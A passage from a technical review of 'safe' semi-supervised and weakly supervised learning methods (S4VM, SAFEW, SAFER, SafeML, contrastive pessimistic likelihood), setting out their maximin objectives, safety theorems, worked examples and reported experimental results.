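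S4VM then scores possible answers against the candidates. Take any labelling y of the unlabelled points and suppose that candidate ŷ is the truth. Let earn(y, ŷ) be the number of points that y gets right and the baseline gets wrong, and let lose(y, ŷ) be the number that y gets wrong and the baseline gets right. The score of y is

J(y, ŷ) = earn(y, ŷ) − λ · lose(y, ŷ).

The constant λ represents how much the user wants to avoid losses. Li and Zhou set it to 3 for the faster version, so one lost point cancels three gained points.

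The true labelling is unknown, so S4VM makes a maximin choice. It looks for the labelling ȳ whose lowest score across the candidate set M is as high as possible:

ȳ = argmax over y of min over ŷ in M of J(y, ŷ).

Here y can be any labelling, including one that mixes parts of several candidates, so the final answer may not correspond to any single boundary that the SVM can draw. R Documentation's *Safe Semi-supervised Support Vector Machine (S4VM)* warns users about this, and its example includes a comment that the solution "does not seem to make a lot of sense". The 2015 version by Li and Zhou adds a way to make predictions for new examples.

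With 1,400 unlabelled points there are 2¹⁴⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to check. But overruling the baseline at a point changes the score by either +1 or −λ, whatever happens at the other points, so the score is a linear function of y. S4VM temporarily lets each label take any value between −1 and 1 and maximises a number θ subject to θ ≤ J(y, ŷ) for every candidate ŷ. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly.

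S4VM then rounds each value to the nearest label. Rounding can lower the worst-case score, so if the rounded answer's worst-case score is below zero, S4VM returns the baseline's predictions instead. This fallback protects against a poor solution to the optimisation problem, but it can't detect that the candidates themselves are wrong, because it uses them to compute the score.

If the user knows how probable each candidate is, S4VM can use the simpler method of maximising the expected score. Let p be the total probability of the candidates that disagree with the baseline on a given point. Overruling the baseline there has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ), or 75% for λ = 3. Without these probabilities, the maximin choice maximises the expected score under the least favourable ones.

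### The safety theorem and its proof

Li and Zhou proved that if the true labelling y* is in the candidate set and λ is at least 1, then ȳ is at least as accurate as the baseline's labelling s on the unlabelled points.

1. The baseline neither gains nor loses points against itself, so J(s, ŷ) = 0 for every candidate ŷ. Its worst-case score is therefore 0.
2. S4VM could have chosen s but chose ȳ, which has the highest worst-case score of all labellings. The worst-case score of ȳ is therefore at least 0.
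3. The truth is one of the candidates, so J(ȳ, y*) can't be lower than the worst-case score. Hence J(ȳ, y*) ≥ 0.
4. By the definition of J, this means that earn(ȳ, y*) ≥ λ · lose(ȳ, y*). Since λ is at least 1, ȳ gains at least as many correct answers as it loses.

Only the second step uses the best answer, and it requires just that this answer's worst-case score be at least 0. The approximate solution with the fallback rule also meets this requirement, so it has the same guarantee.

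The proof also requires that the method can always return the baseline's labelling. Mey and Loog restate the method as a choice among the candidates only, and in that form it would not be safe. Suppose the baseline is ++++ and the candidates are −−++ and ++−−. If the method has to pick a candidate and the other one is correct, it gets all four points wrong, while the baseline gets two right.

Any procedure could supply the candidates, because the proof does not depend on low density. Li's later scheme uses convex combinations of learners instead of boundaries.

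### A worked example

Suppose there are four unlabelled points and λ = 3. The baseline predicts ++++, and the two candidates are ++−− and +−−+. The table gives the scores of five possible answers.

| Answer | Score if ++−− is true | Score if +−−+ is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ++++ (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ++−− | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| +−−+ | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| +−−− | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| ++−+ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

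The answer ++−− scores −2 if +−−+ is true, because overruling the baseline gains 1 on the third point and loses 3 on the fourth. The other eleven labellings all have negative worst-case scores, so S4VM chooses ++−+. It overrules the baseline only on the third point, where both candidates disagree with the baseline. If either candidate is true, S4VM gets three points right and the baseline gets two.

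With λ = 1, the answer +−−− would do equally well in the worst case. Under either candidate, it makes two good changes and one bad one, for a score of 1. A higher λ makes S4VM reject answers with this mix of good and bad changes.

Now suppose that the truth is ++++, which is outside the candidate set. The baseline gets all four points right and S4VM gets three, so using the unlabelled data reduces accuracy from 100% to 75%. The score of ++−+ against this truth is −3, but S4VM never computes it. The harm comes from an error that all the candidates share, and S4VM has no safeguard where they all agree.

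A larger candidate set would reduce this risk but leave less room for improvement. If the set contained every possible labelling, it would include the baseline's own. Any change would then have a negative worst-case score, so S4VM would always return the baseline. Krijthe and Loog conclude that a safe semi-supervised SVM is impossible without untestable assumptions.

S4VM can be harmless even when no candidate exactly matches the truth. Suppose S4VM changes the baseline's predictions on 100 points with λ = 3. A worst-case score of at least 0 means that under every candidate at least 75 of the changes are right and at most 25 are wrong. If the truth differs from some candidate on up to 25 of those 100 points, at most 50 of the changes are wrong, and accuracy doesn't fall. With λ = 1, up to 50 of the changes could already be wrong under a candidate, so any difference between that candidate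 and the truth on these points could lower accuracy.

### What happened in the experiments

Li and Zhou's main experiment tested the faster version of S4VM on 23 datasets, each with between 232 and 1,500 examples. Seven were standard benchmarks for semi-supervised learning, and sixteen came from UCI, a public archive. Li and Zhou tried a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, and an RBF kernel, which allows a curved one.

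They compared S4VM with TSVM and with two simpler ways of using the same candidates. One takes the candidate with the lowest objective, and the other combines all the candidates with equal weights. The table counts the comparisons in which each method was significantly worse or better than the ordinary SVM. (The published counts add up to 44 for each number of labels, although 23 datasets and two kernels would make 46.)

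| Method | Average accuracy, 10 labels (linear / RBF) | Worse / better, 10 labels | Average accuracy, 100 labels (linear / RBF) | Worse / better, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 71.3% / 69.7% | – | 82.4% / 81.8% | – |
| TSVM | 72.2% / 71.3% | 12 / 13 | 82.3% / 82.0% | 17 / 10 |
| Lowest objective | 71.1% / 70.6% | 6 / 8 | 82.7% / 83.0% | 3 / 15 |
| Equal weights | 69.1% / 70.2% | 15 / 7 | 81.3% / 81.8% | 12 / 8 |
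| S4VM | 71.8% / 70.6% | 0 / 12 | 82.5% / 82.5% | 0 / 14 |

With ten labels, TSVM had a higher average than S4VM, but it did significant harm almost as often as it brought a significant improvement. S4VM brought significant improvements nearly as often as TSVM and did no significant harm. With a hundred labels, S4VM had a higher average than TSVM. Taking the candidate with the lowest objective gave slightly better averages than S4VM at that size, but it was significantly worse than the ordinary SVM in three comparisons.

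The results for equal weights cast doubt on Li and Zhou's suggestion that S4VM benefits from combining several models. Equal weighting combines the same candidates, yet with ten labels it did significant harm in 15 comparisons. A likelier explanation is that S4VM departs from the baseline only where the candidates strongly support a change. With λ = 3, it can also tolerate some errors in the candidates.

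Li and Zhou tested the slower, simulated-annealing version on 12 datasets with the RBF kernel. It was never significantly worse than the ordinary SVM either, but it was significantly better on only three datasets when given ten labels and on one when given a hundred. With a hundred labels, its average accuracy was 85.4%, the same as the ordinary SVM's.

The faster version of S4VM was not very sensitive to its settings. On five datasets with ten labels, Li and Zhou varied λ from 2 to 5, the number of candidates from 10 to 30, and the number of random starting points from 100 to 300. None of these changes made it significantly worse than the baseline. This is useful because ten labels are too few to tune the settings reliably.

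### The price of caution

S4VM can miss most of the benefit of unlabelled data, even on a dataset that should suit it. In g241c, the clusters match the classes by construction. With a linear kernel and ten labels, accuracy on this dataset was 54.5% for the ordinary SVM, 78.3% for TSVM and 54.6% for S4VM.

Caution explains only part of the shortfall. Even the best candidate, picked with hindsight, averaged only 60.6% accuracy, so the search had not found a boundary as good as TSVM's. The maximin choice then lost most of the improvement that remained. With a hundred labels, the best candidate averaged 78.5%, close to TSVM's 80.0%, but S4VM reached only 75.3%, compared with 74.5% for the ordinary SVM. The cautious choice accounts for most of the missed benefit in the hundred-label case.

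S3VM-us, an earlier method proposed in *Improving Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines Through Unlabeled Instances Selection* (Li and Zhou, 2010), had the same weakness. It starts from the predictions of an ordinary SVM and a semi-supervised one. Where the two disagree, it groups the data into clusters and uses the clusters to measure how close each point is to the nearest positive and negative labels. It considers switching to the semi-supervised predictions only for points that are clearly closer to one class. On g241c with ten labels and somewhat different settings, it raised accuracy from 53.2% to 53.5%, while TSVM reached 78.9%. Li and Zhou (2015) say that S3VM-us often improves performance much less than ordinary semi-supervised SVMs do, and they present S4VM as a way to be safe and still perform well.

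On other datasets, the more cautious S4VM was nearly as accurate as TSVM, or more accurate. With a hundred labels and an RBF kernel on USPS, a set of handwritten digits, S4VM raised accuracy from 83.1% to 91.0%, compared with 91.7% for TSVM. On another set of digits, with ten labels and a linear kernel, TSVM reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 87.1%, while S4VM increased it to 93.5%. Someone with only ten labels cannot reliably tell in advance which kind of dataset they have.

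### How often the theorem applied

Li and Zhou's figures suggest that a low-density boundary matched the truth even less often than their word "seldom" implies. Their theorem requires the truth to be in the candidate set, which would make the best candidate 100% accurate. The best candidate's accuracy averaged about 74% with ten labels and about 83% with a hundred. It didn't average 100% on any dataset, so the theorem's condition failed in at least one run on every dataset.

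The balance constraint alone can exclude the true labelling. In Li and Zhou's settings, the proportion of positives in a candidate must be within five percentage points of the proportion among the labelled examples. Suppose half of a large pool is positive and someone labels ten examples at random. The true labelling satisfies the constraint only if exactly five of the ten are positive, which happens about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, even a perfect search cannot find it. With a hundred labels, the true labelling satisfies the constraint about 73% of the time.

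The evidence for S4VM therefore comes from the experiments, where small, statistically insignificant losses were fairly common. The faster version's average accuracy was below the ordinary SVM's in 10 of the 46 published results with ten labels and in 9 of the 46 with a hundred. Seventeen of these nineteen losses were half a point or less, and the largest was the 1.2-point drop on the liver dataset. There were no significant losses, which is mildly reassuring because two equally accurate methods would produce about two in 88 comparisons by chance.

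Still, the test can miss losses that a user would care about. If the difference between S4VM and the baseline has a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run, S4VM can average 1.1 points worse over 30 runs and still count as tied. On a dataset of congressional votes with ten labelled examples, Li and Zhou's test counted a tie even though the simulated-annealing version of S4VM reduced average accuracy from 87.0% to 85.4%. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 6.0 points, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary SVM.

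## Combining weakly supervised models with the baseline

S4VM's safety theorem does not depend on where the candidates come from. Guo and Li (2018), in *A General Formulation for Safely Exploiting Weakly Supervised Data*, use this property in SAFEW, a method that combines the predictions of several weakly supervised base learners to beat the baseline in the worst case. The learners can be trained on noisy labels, unlabelled data, or data from a related problem. The last case is domain adaptation, which uses labelled data from one setting to make predictions in another. Li, Guo and Zhou (2021) count it as a form of incomplete supervision in the journal version, *Towards Safe Weakly Supervised Learning*.

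### The objective

Suppose n base learners make predictions y₁, …, yₙ on u unlabelled examples, and the baseline predicts y₀. Each of these is a list of u numbers, which are +1 or −1 in classification and can take any value in regression. SAFEW assumes that the true labels y* are a weighted average of the learners' predictions:

y* = Σ αᵢyᵢ, where no weight αᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

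Nobody knows the right weights, so SAFEW guards against every choice in a permitted set M. It looks for the answer y that achieves

max over y of min over α in M of [ℓ(y₀, Σ αᵢyᵢ) − ℓ(y, Σ αᵢyᵢ)].

The expression in brackets is the baseline's loss minus the answer's loss. If α gives the true weights, this difference is the gain over the baseline. As with S4VM, the method could always return the baseline, so if the assumption holds, its answer has no higher loss than the baseline on the given unlabelled examples.

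### Regression: moving the baseline to the nearest weighted average

With squared loss, the problem has a simple geometric solution. If we knew the weights, the best answer would be the weighted average itself, which would have a loss of zero. The gain would then be the baseline's squared distance from that average. The least favourable weights are those that make this distance smallest, so SAFEW only has to minimise

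‖Σ αᵢyᵢ − y₀‖².

This is a quadratic program, a standard problem that software can solve quickly. *Learning Safe Prediction for Semi-Supervised Regression* (Li, Zha and Zhou, 2017) had already used this solution in a regression method called SAFER.

The weighted averages of the learners' predictions form their convex hull, which is a line segment for two learners and a triangle for three. SAFER returns the point in the hull nearest to the baseline, called the baseline's projection onto the hull. If the baseline is outside the hull, the projection is closer to every point in the hull than the baseline is. If the truth is in the hull, the squared error falls by at least the squared distance between the baseline and its projection.

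Suppose there are two unlabelled examples, the learners predict (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the baseline predicts (1, 1). The hull of the learners' predictions is the segment between them, where the two values add up to 1, and its nearest point to the baseline is (0.5, 0.5). If the truth is (0.8, 0.2), which lies on the segment, replacing the baseline's prediction with this point reduces the total squared error from 0.68 to 0.18. This drop of 0.50 equals the squared distance between (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). If the truth is (1, 0.9), which lies off the segment, the same replacement raises the error from 0.01 to 0.41.

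The method helps whenever the truth is closer to the new answer than to the baseline, even if the truth lies outside the hull. In this example, that means the two true values add up to less than 1.5. This matters in practice because, with three learners and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the hull is a flat triangle in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and real labels will almost never lie exactly on it. The learners can still be useful if they are right about the direction in which the baseline is wrong.

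A larger hull, like a larger candidate set in S4VM, weakens the assumption but reduces the possible gain. Suppose a third learner in the example predicts (0.9, 0.9). The point in the hull nearest the baseline is now (0.9, 0.9). If the truth is (0.8, 0.2), the error falls to 0.50 instead of 0.18. If the truth is (1, 0.9), the error is 0.01, the same as the baseline's, so adding the third learner removes the harm.

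Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014), in *Magging*, found the same trade-off in a different problem. They wanted to estimate the effects common to several groups of data when the relationship between features and outcome might differ between groups. Their method fits a regression in each group and then chooses the weighted average whose predictions are closest to zero, so zero is the baseline. If a feature's effect is 2 in one group and 1 in another, the method gives it an effect of 1. If the effects are 2 and −1, they can cancel, and the method gives it an effect of 0. Adding a group either leaves the answer unchanged or moves it closer to zero.

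Similarly, SAFEW returns the baseline if the baseline lies inside the hull. *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (2014) notes that no gain can be guaranteed in this case, and treats a zero result as a warning that ordinary regression may not suit the data. Unlike SAFEW, Magging combines the fitted models themselves, so its result also applies to new examples. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) also uses a quadratic program to weight models from several sources.

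Guo and Li extend the shortcut of minimising the baseline's distance from the hull to other regression losses, including mean absolute loss, but this extension is unsafe. If the baseline predicts (0, 0) and the learners predict (0, 0.5) and (1, 0), the nearest weighted average by absolute distance is (0, 0.5). If the second learner is exactly right, the truth is in the hull, yet choosing this average raises the total absolute error from 1 to 1.5. The shortcut chooses the least favourable weights before the answer, whereas the safety argument requires an answer that is no worse than the baseline under any weights. The order makes no difference with squared loss, but it can with absolute loss. Guo and Li used squared loss in their regression experiments, so this flaw doesn't affect their results.

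### Classification: a weighted vote

For classification, Guo and Li use the hinge loss. Let zⱼ be the weighted average of the learners' labels for example j. It lies between −1 and 1, so the hinge loss of a label yⱼ against it is 1 − yⱼzⱼ. For known weights, the best label is the sign of zⱼ, which amounts to a weighted vote. Substituting this into the objective leaves the problem of choosing weights that minimise

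(1/u) Σ (|zⱼ| − y₀ⱼzⱼ).

Each term is 0 where the vote agrees with the baseline and 2|zⱼ| where it doesn't. SAFEW therefore chooses the weights that make the votes against the baseline as weak as possible, and changes the baseline's prediction only where such votes remain. These weights can be found with a linear program. Guo and Li note that the reduction requires a loss that is linear in the predictions, so it does not work for logistic or cross-entropy loss.

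In the S4VM example, the baseline was ++++ and the candidates were ++−− and +−−+. SAFEW gives the two candidates equal weight, so their average is (1, 0, −1, 0). The average has the opposite sign to the baseline on the third point, and the second and fourth points are tied. If tied points keep the baseline's label, the result is ++−+, the same as S4VM's.

But ties can break the guarantee. Suppose the baseline predicts +++++ and three learners predict −+−+−, −−+−+ and +−−−−. The linear program gives the first two learners half the weight each and the third none, so the average is −1 on the first point and 0 on the other four. If ties again go to the baseline, the answer is −++++. If the third learner is right on every point, the baseline gets one point right and this answer gets none. The exact maximin answer would still be safe, but taking the sign of the average doesn't always find it. S4VM's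 fallback rule would catch this problem.

### Restricting the weights

If M contains all possible weights, SAFEW must guard against its worst learner being right about everything. Ruling out some weights makes it less conservative. Someone who knows that one learner is more reliable than another can require the more reliable one to have at least as much weight as the other. Guo and Li also propose a restriction based on how much the learners agree with one another, which doesn't require such knowledge.

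For two learners i and j, let Cᵢⱼ be the number of examples on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, which can be computed without true labels. If the average of the learners' predictions, weighted by α, were the truth, learner i's score of right answers minus wrong ones would be Σⱼ Cᵢⱼαⱼ. Guo and Li allow only weights that give every learner a score of at least δ. For regression they instead use covariances between the predictions, an idea from Bates and Granger's 1969 work on combining forecasts.

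They describe δ as a minimum standard for the learners, such as being better than random guessing. In their experiments, they chose it by cross-validation from the range 0.5u to 0.7u. For classification, this is much stricter than beating random guessing, because a score of 0.5u means that a learner is right on 75% of the examples, and 0.7u means 85%. If one of the learners is only 65% accurate, the restriction excludes the true labelling.

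Agreement is also poor evidence of accuracy, because models that make the same mistakes agree with each other. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) explains that voting helps if the models disagree where the majority is right and agree where it is wrong, because then few correct models are outvoted. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the majority is right where the models disagree, so the ensemble is not guaranteed to improve on its members. The problem is especially serious for models that all trained on the same noisy labels.

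### Whether the assumption is weaker than S4VM's

S4VM's theorem requires one candidate to be exactly right. Guo and Li require only that some weighted average be exactly right, and they call this condition "looser and more practical", a description Li repeats in his later summary. It is looser for regression. In the example with learners (1, 0) and (0, 1), S4VM's condition would allow only those two points, while SAFEW's allows the whole segment between them.

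For classification with hard labels, the condition is no looser than S4VM's, which requires one learner to be right on all the examples. A weighted average can equal a true label of +1 or −1 only if every learner with positive weight predicts that label. If ten learners have equal weight, and nine predict +1 and one predicts −1, the average is 0.8, which matches neither label. For the average to match the truth on all the examples, every learner with positive weight must therefore be right on all of them.

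With hard labels and unrestricted weights, SAFEW's objective is also the same as S4VM's with λ = 1, except that the candidates differ. The gain in hinge loss under a weighted average of the learners is the weighted average of the gains under each learner, so the worst case always occurs when a single learner has all the weight. If learner i is right, the gain is 2/u times the difference between the number of points the answer gains and the number it loses. SAFEW therefore lacks the extra protection that Li and Zhou got from setting λ to 3.

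The agreement restriction can even make the condition impossible to meet. Suppose two learners agree on 60% of the examples and δ is 0.5u. Each learner's weight must then be between 0.375 and 0.625. Where the learners disagree, their weighted average is between −0.25 and 0.25, so it can't equal any hard label. No labelling satisfies the theorem's assumption, so the theorem provides no protection.

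Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, build the set of possible truths from estimated error rates instead of weighted averages. Their labels are guessed by simple rules, such as whether a review contains a particular word. They estimate how often each rule is wrong, with a margin of error, and keep every assignment of label probabilities consistent with those estimates. If a rule's error rate is estimated at 15% to 25%, any hard labelling on which the rule is wrong that often fits that estimate. They then choose the predictions with the lowest worst-case loss over this set. The method assumes that the true label probabilities lie in the set. This is easier to satisfy than SAFEW's assumption, but it depends on good estimates of the error rates. The method also doesn't compare its loss with a supervised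 baseline's.

### How much harm is possible when the assumption fails

Guo and Li also prove a limit on the harm. Take the weighted average in M with the lowest loss against the truth, and let the residual ε be the difference between the truth and that average. Write ‖ε‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values in ε. Let η be a number such that changing the labels by a total of d changes the loss by at most ηd. The gain over the baseline is then at least

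−2η‖ε‖₁.

The proof first treats the nearby average as the ground truth, in which case the answer is at least as good as the baseline. Replacing the average with the actual ground truth can lower the baseline's loss by at most η‖ε‖₁ and raise the answer's loss by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of 2.

Usefully, the bound depends on the quality of the best weighted average, not directly on the number of learners. But it allows a large drop in accuracy. With hard labels and hinge loss, the best average is the most accurate learner, if M permits it. If that learner is right on 80% of the examples, the bound allows accuracy to fall 40 percentage points below the baseline's.

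Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for SAFER. If all predictions and labels are between 0 and 1, the mean squared error rises by at most 2‖ε‖₁/u, where u is the number of unlabelled examples and ε is the difference between the truth and the closest weighted average of the models' predictions. In the example where the truth was (1, 0.9), the closest average is (0.55, 0.45), so ε is (0.45, 0.45). The bound allows a rise of 0.9, and the actual rise is 0.2. In their experiments, the baseline's mean squared error averaged 0.034 with ten labels. If the closest average were off by 0.05 on each example, the bound would allow a rise of 0.1, about three times the baseline's error. Li and colleagues report that SAFER usually worked well even though the closest average didn't match the truth.

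### Results with noisy labels and with data from another domain

Guo and Li first tested SAFEW on noisy labels, using eight standard classification datasets. They used 80% of each dataset for training and kept correct labels for 30% of the training examples. They flipped each label in the other 70% with a probability between 10% and 40%. The baseline was an SVM trained only on the correct labels. SAFEW combined logistic regression, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier, all trained as though every label were correct.

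The competing methods included bagged decision trees and a version of logistic regression designed for noisy labels. Over 30 repetitions, they often did worse than the baseline, especially at high noise rates. Guo and Li report that SAFEW avoided this and had the best average accuracy. In the main paper, they plotted these results as curves but did not count wins, ties and losses. The noise was also the mildest kind, since labels in both classes were flipped at the same rate, regardless of the features.

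The domain adaptation experiments used two collections. The first was of posts from internet newsgroups. In each of six tasks, the learner had to separate two broad topics, such as computing and science, but the older labelled posts and the new ones came from different subtopics. The second was of readings for landmine detection, with five leafy areas as the source and five sandy areas as the targets. The baseline was a logistic regression trained on the few labels from the target domain, which covered 10% of the newsgroup posts and 5% of the landmine readings.

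SAFEW used three base learners. One pooled the data from both domains, while the other two, MIDA and TCA, first extracted features that behave similarly in both. TrAdaBoost, which reweights the source examples, was included for comparison. The table shows how often each method was significantly better than, tied with or worse than the baseline.

| Method | Newsgroups: average accuracy | Better / tied / worse | Landmines: average accuracy | Better / tied / worse |
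|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.8% | – | 94.1% | – |
| Pooled data | 78.1% | 1 / 2 / 3 | 93.9% | 0 / 3 / 2 |
| MIDA | 82.0% | 4 / 1 / 1 | 94.1% | 2 / 1 / 2 |
| TCA | 81.1% | 3 / 2 / 1 | 93.9% | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| TrAdaBoost | 80.8% | 3 / 2 / 1 | 93.4% | 1 / 2 / 2 |
| SAFEW | 83.0% | 5 / 1 / 0 | 94.6% | 3 / 2 / 0 |

SAFEW did better than its theory predicts. In all eleven tasks, it was either more accurate than its best base learner or within about 0.2 points of it, although the best learner changed from task to task. The objective selects a combination that departs as little as possible from the baseline, without regard to which learner is most accurate. *Reliable Weakly Supervised Learning* (2019) describes worst-case methods as bringing only conservative improvements, which fits S4VM's results on some datasets but not SAFEW's results here. Choosing δ by cross-validation may have helped,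 since it gives the labelled data some influence over the weights. Guo and Li didn't include a plain average of the same three learners in these experiments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the maximin weights.

### Regression results and the comparison with plain averaging

The regression experiment includes a plain average. Guo and Li used eight datasets, on subjects such as body fat and house prices, and scaled all values to between 0 and 1. They labelled ten examples at random and repeated each test 30 times. The baseline, 1NN, copies the value of the nearest labelled example. The three base learners used self-training, which means they trained on their own pseudo-labels. Two averaged the three nearest neighbours, using different measures of distance, and the third used least squares.

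| Method | Mean squared error | Better / tied / worse than 1NN |
|---|---|---|
| 1NN (baseline) | 0.035 | – |
| Self-training, neighbours (Euclidean) | 0.030 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Self-training, neighbours (cosine) | 0.029 | 3 / 4 / 1 |
| Self-training, least squares | 0.035 | 3 / 3 / 2 |
| Plain average of the three | 0.029 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| SAFER | 0.030 | 6 / 2 / 0 |
| SAFEW | 0.028 | 6 / 2 / 0 |

(SAFER's published average is 0.030, but its eight published results average 0.028.)

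SAFEW's advantage over plain averaging comes almost entirely from the body fat data. There the baseline's error was 0.019, the two neighbour methods scored 0.018 and 0.019, and least squares scored 0.041. Plain averaging gave least squares a third of the weight, which raised the average's error to 0.023, while SAFEW's error was 0.017. On the other seven datasets, the plain average and SAFEW both had a mean error of about 0.029.

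Plain averaging is hard to beat because it has a guarantee of its own. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) states that, for any convex loss, the loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the learners' losses. With squared loss, the difference is the average squared distance of the predictions from their average. In the earlier example with the truth at (0.8, 0.2), the two learners have squared errors of 0.08 and 1.28, which average 0.68. Each prediction is at a squared distance of 0.50 from their average, (0.5, 0.5), so the error of the average is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

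This guarantee needs no assumption about the truth, but it compares the average with the learners instead of the baseline. On the body fat data, the three learners had a mean error of 0.026, so the plain average could do worse than the baseline's 0.019, and did, without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also concerns accuracy on the target labels, so fitting each learner well to its own weak labels is not enough to make the average accurate. *Local Boosting for Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) gives an example where two learners each fit their own source of weak labels well, but their weighted average has an error of at least one half on the two sources together.

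The original SAFER experiment, which used the same baseline on ten datasets, gave similar results. With ten labels, equal weighting had an average error of 0.026, with seven significant improvements and two significant losses, while SAFER had an average error of 0.027, with seven improvements and no losses. With five labels, the average error was 0.033 for equal weighting and 0.032 for SAFER, and again equal weighting had two significant losses and SAFER had none. In both settings, equal weighting lost on the body fat and space_ga datasets, where the least squares learner did far worse than the baseline. SAFER also increased the error slightly in some cases counted as ties. With five labels, for example, the error on a dataset about cars rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

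The maximin weights therefore made little difference to the average result. They did protect against a bad learner, which is the purpose of a safe method, but the evidence for this comes from very few datasets. With enough labels, one could also have identified the bad learner and removed it. That is difficult with ten labels. Having so few labels also casts doubt on how SAFEW chose δ, because five-fold cross-validation leaves only two labelled examples to test on in each round.

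The choice of baseline also makes the gains hard to interpret. 1NN copies the value of a single neighbour, which is unstable, and averaging three neighbours can reduce the error without any unlabelled data. Two of the three base learners averaged three neighbours, so part of the improvement over 1NN may not come from self-training.

### Examples with several labels at once

*Learning safe multi-label prediction for weakly labeled data* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to examples that can have several labels, such as a photograph labelled both "sky" and "flower". Its method, SafeML, also assumes that the truth is a weighted average of the base learners' predictions. It scores predictions by F1, which balances missed labels against false ones, or by the share of correct labels among the top few predictions.

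Unlike SAFEW, SafeML maximises the worst-case score itself instead of the gain over the baseline, so its theorem does not directly concern safety. The theorem gives a minimum score, calculated by taking each learner's lowest agreement with any other learner and choosing the highest of these values. Wei and colleagues found that this number was higher than the baseline's actual score on five datasets, and they present this as evidence of safety. But five identical learners would agree perfectly however inaccurate they were. The number is a valid minimum only if the truth is in the hull, which for identical learners would mean that they were all perfect.

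In experiments with 15% of the examples labelled, SafeML raised the average F1 over eight datasets from 0.279 to 0.408 when every label counted equally, with significant improvements on all eight. When every individual decision counted equally, it raised F1 from 0.424 to 0.556, with improvements on seven datasets and a tie on the other. Running S4VM separately for each label significantly lowered the second measure on one dataset, so safety on each label did not carry over to the combined score.

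These gains are weak evidence about unlabelled data, however, because SafeML's five base learners were SVMs trained on random subsets of the labelled examples. The unlabelled examples affected only how SafeML combined the SVMs' predictions. An ensemble called ECC, which used no unlabelled data, also had no significant losses on either F1 measure, with averages of 0.340 and 0.520. ECC did have significant losses on the accuracy of the top predictions, where SafeML had none.

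## Demanding safety for every possible labelling

S4VM and SAFEW are guaranteed to be safe only if the true labels fit an assumption, and a user with few labels can't check whether they do. Krijthe and Loog think such methods aren't truly safe. They want a method to do no worse than the baseline under every possible labelling, since one of them must be correct.

As with S4VM, if performance means the number of correct answers, a method that must be safe for every labelling cannot change any predicted class. It can still change its scores or probabilities, which can lower its loss. Loog and Krijthe therefore measure safety by the quantity that training optimises.

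### Contrast and pessimism

Loog (2015), in *Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification*, starts with generative classifiers, which model the features and the label together. He measures their fit by the log-likelihood, the sum of log p(x, y | θ) over the examples. One old way to use unlabelled data, which Loog traces to Hartley and Rao in 1968, is to choose the parameters and missing labels that together maximise the likelihood. This is optimistic because it assumes the missing labels are the ones that fit the model best, whereas Loog assumes they are the ones that fit it worst.

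Let q be a set of soft labels for the unlabelled points, such as "70% positive", and let L(θ, q) be the log-likelihood of all the data under those labels. Loog's method chooses

θ_semi = argmax over θ of min over q of [L(θ, q) − L(θ_sup, q)],

where θ_sup is the baseline. He calls the subtraction "contrast" and the minimum "pessimism". As with S4VM, the method could always return the baseline, so its answer fits at least as well as the baseline under every labelling, including the true one. Without the subtraction, the method would maximise its own worst-case likelihood, and the baseline could still fit better under the true labels.

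Loog finds the answer by alternately fitting the model to the current soft labels and shifting those labels towards the classes for which the new parameters compare worst with the baseline.

For linear discriminant analysis (LDA), he also proves that the method nearly always improves on the baseline. LDA models each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre and the same shape as the others. In a fitted model, the average of the class centres, weighted by class size, equals the mean of all the data used to fit it. Suppose the labelled data contain two equally large classes with centres at 0 and 4, so their overall mean is 2. If adding the unlabelled points raises the overall mean to 2.5, no labelling of the full dataset could produce equally large classes centred at 0 and 4. The baseline's parameters are then not the best fit under any labelling, so a safe improvement is possible. When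 features vary continuously, the mean of the labelled data differs from the mean of the full dataset with probability 1.

Loog tested the method on 16 datasets, with 1,000 runs on each. The number of labels was small, at twice the number of features plus the number of classes. The likelihood of the labelled and unlabelled data rose in all 16,000 runs, as the theorem requires, and the likelihood of new examples rose in all but two.

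The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The error rate on new examples, averaged over the datasets, fell from 29.4% to 27.6%. A model trained with the true labels of all the unlabelled points would have reached 19.1%, so the method achieved about a sixth of the possible reduction in errors, compared with more than 90% of the possible gain in likelihood on every dataset.

The likelihood improved so much partly because it also measures how well a model describes the features. Loog thinks that most of the gain came from a better estimate of the shape of the clouds. The baseline estimates that shape from a few labelled points, while his method uses all the data. A better description of the features does not always give better predictions. On a dataset of spectrometer readings, the error rate on the labelled and unlabelled points rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, even though the likelihood rose in every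 run. Overfitting may explain some of the rise in errors, because labelled points made up 44% of the data and the baseline had fitted them closely. On new examples from the same dataset, the error rate fell slightly.

As Mey and Loog describe it, the method needs no assumption about the data, but its guarantee concerns likelihood instead of accuracy. Its pessimism does seem to prevent severe failures. An earlier method of Loog's forced the LDA estimates to match the mean and spread of all the data. It had a lower error rate than the new method on seven of the 16 datasets, but on a set of handwritten digits it raised the error rate from the baseline's 16% to 90%.

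### Why hinge and logistic loss leave no room for improvement

Many common classifiers learn only to separate the classes and do not model the features. For these classifiers, Krijthe and Loog proved that whether a safe improvement is possible depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss never rises as the margin grows, as with the hinge and logistic losses, every classifier that differs from the baseline has a higher total loss than the baseline under some labelling.

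The theorem covers linear classifiers with two classes. It assumes that the baseline alone has the lowest loss on the labelled data, where the loss includes any penalty on large weights.

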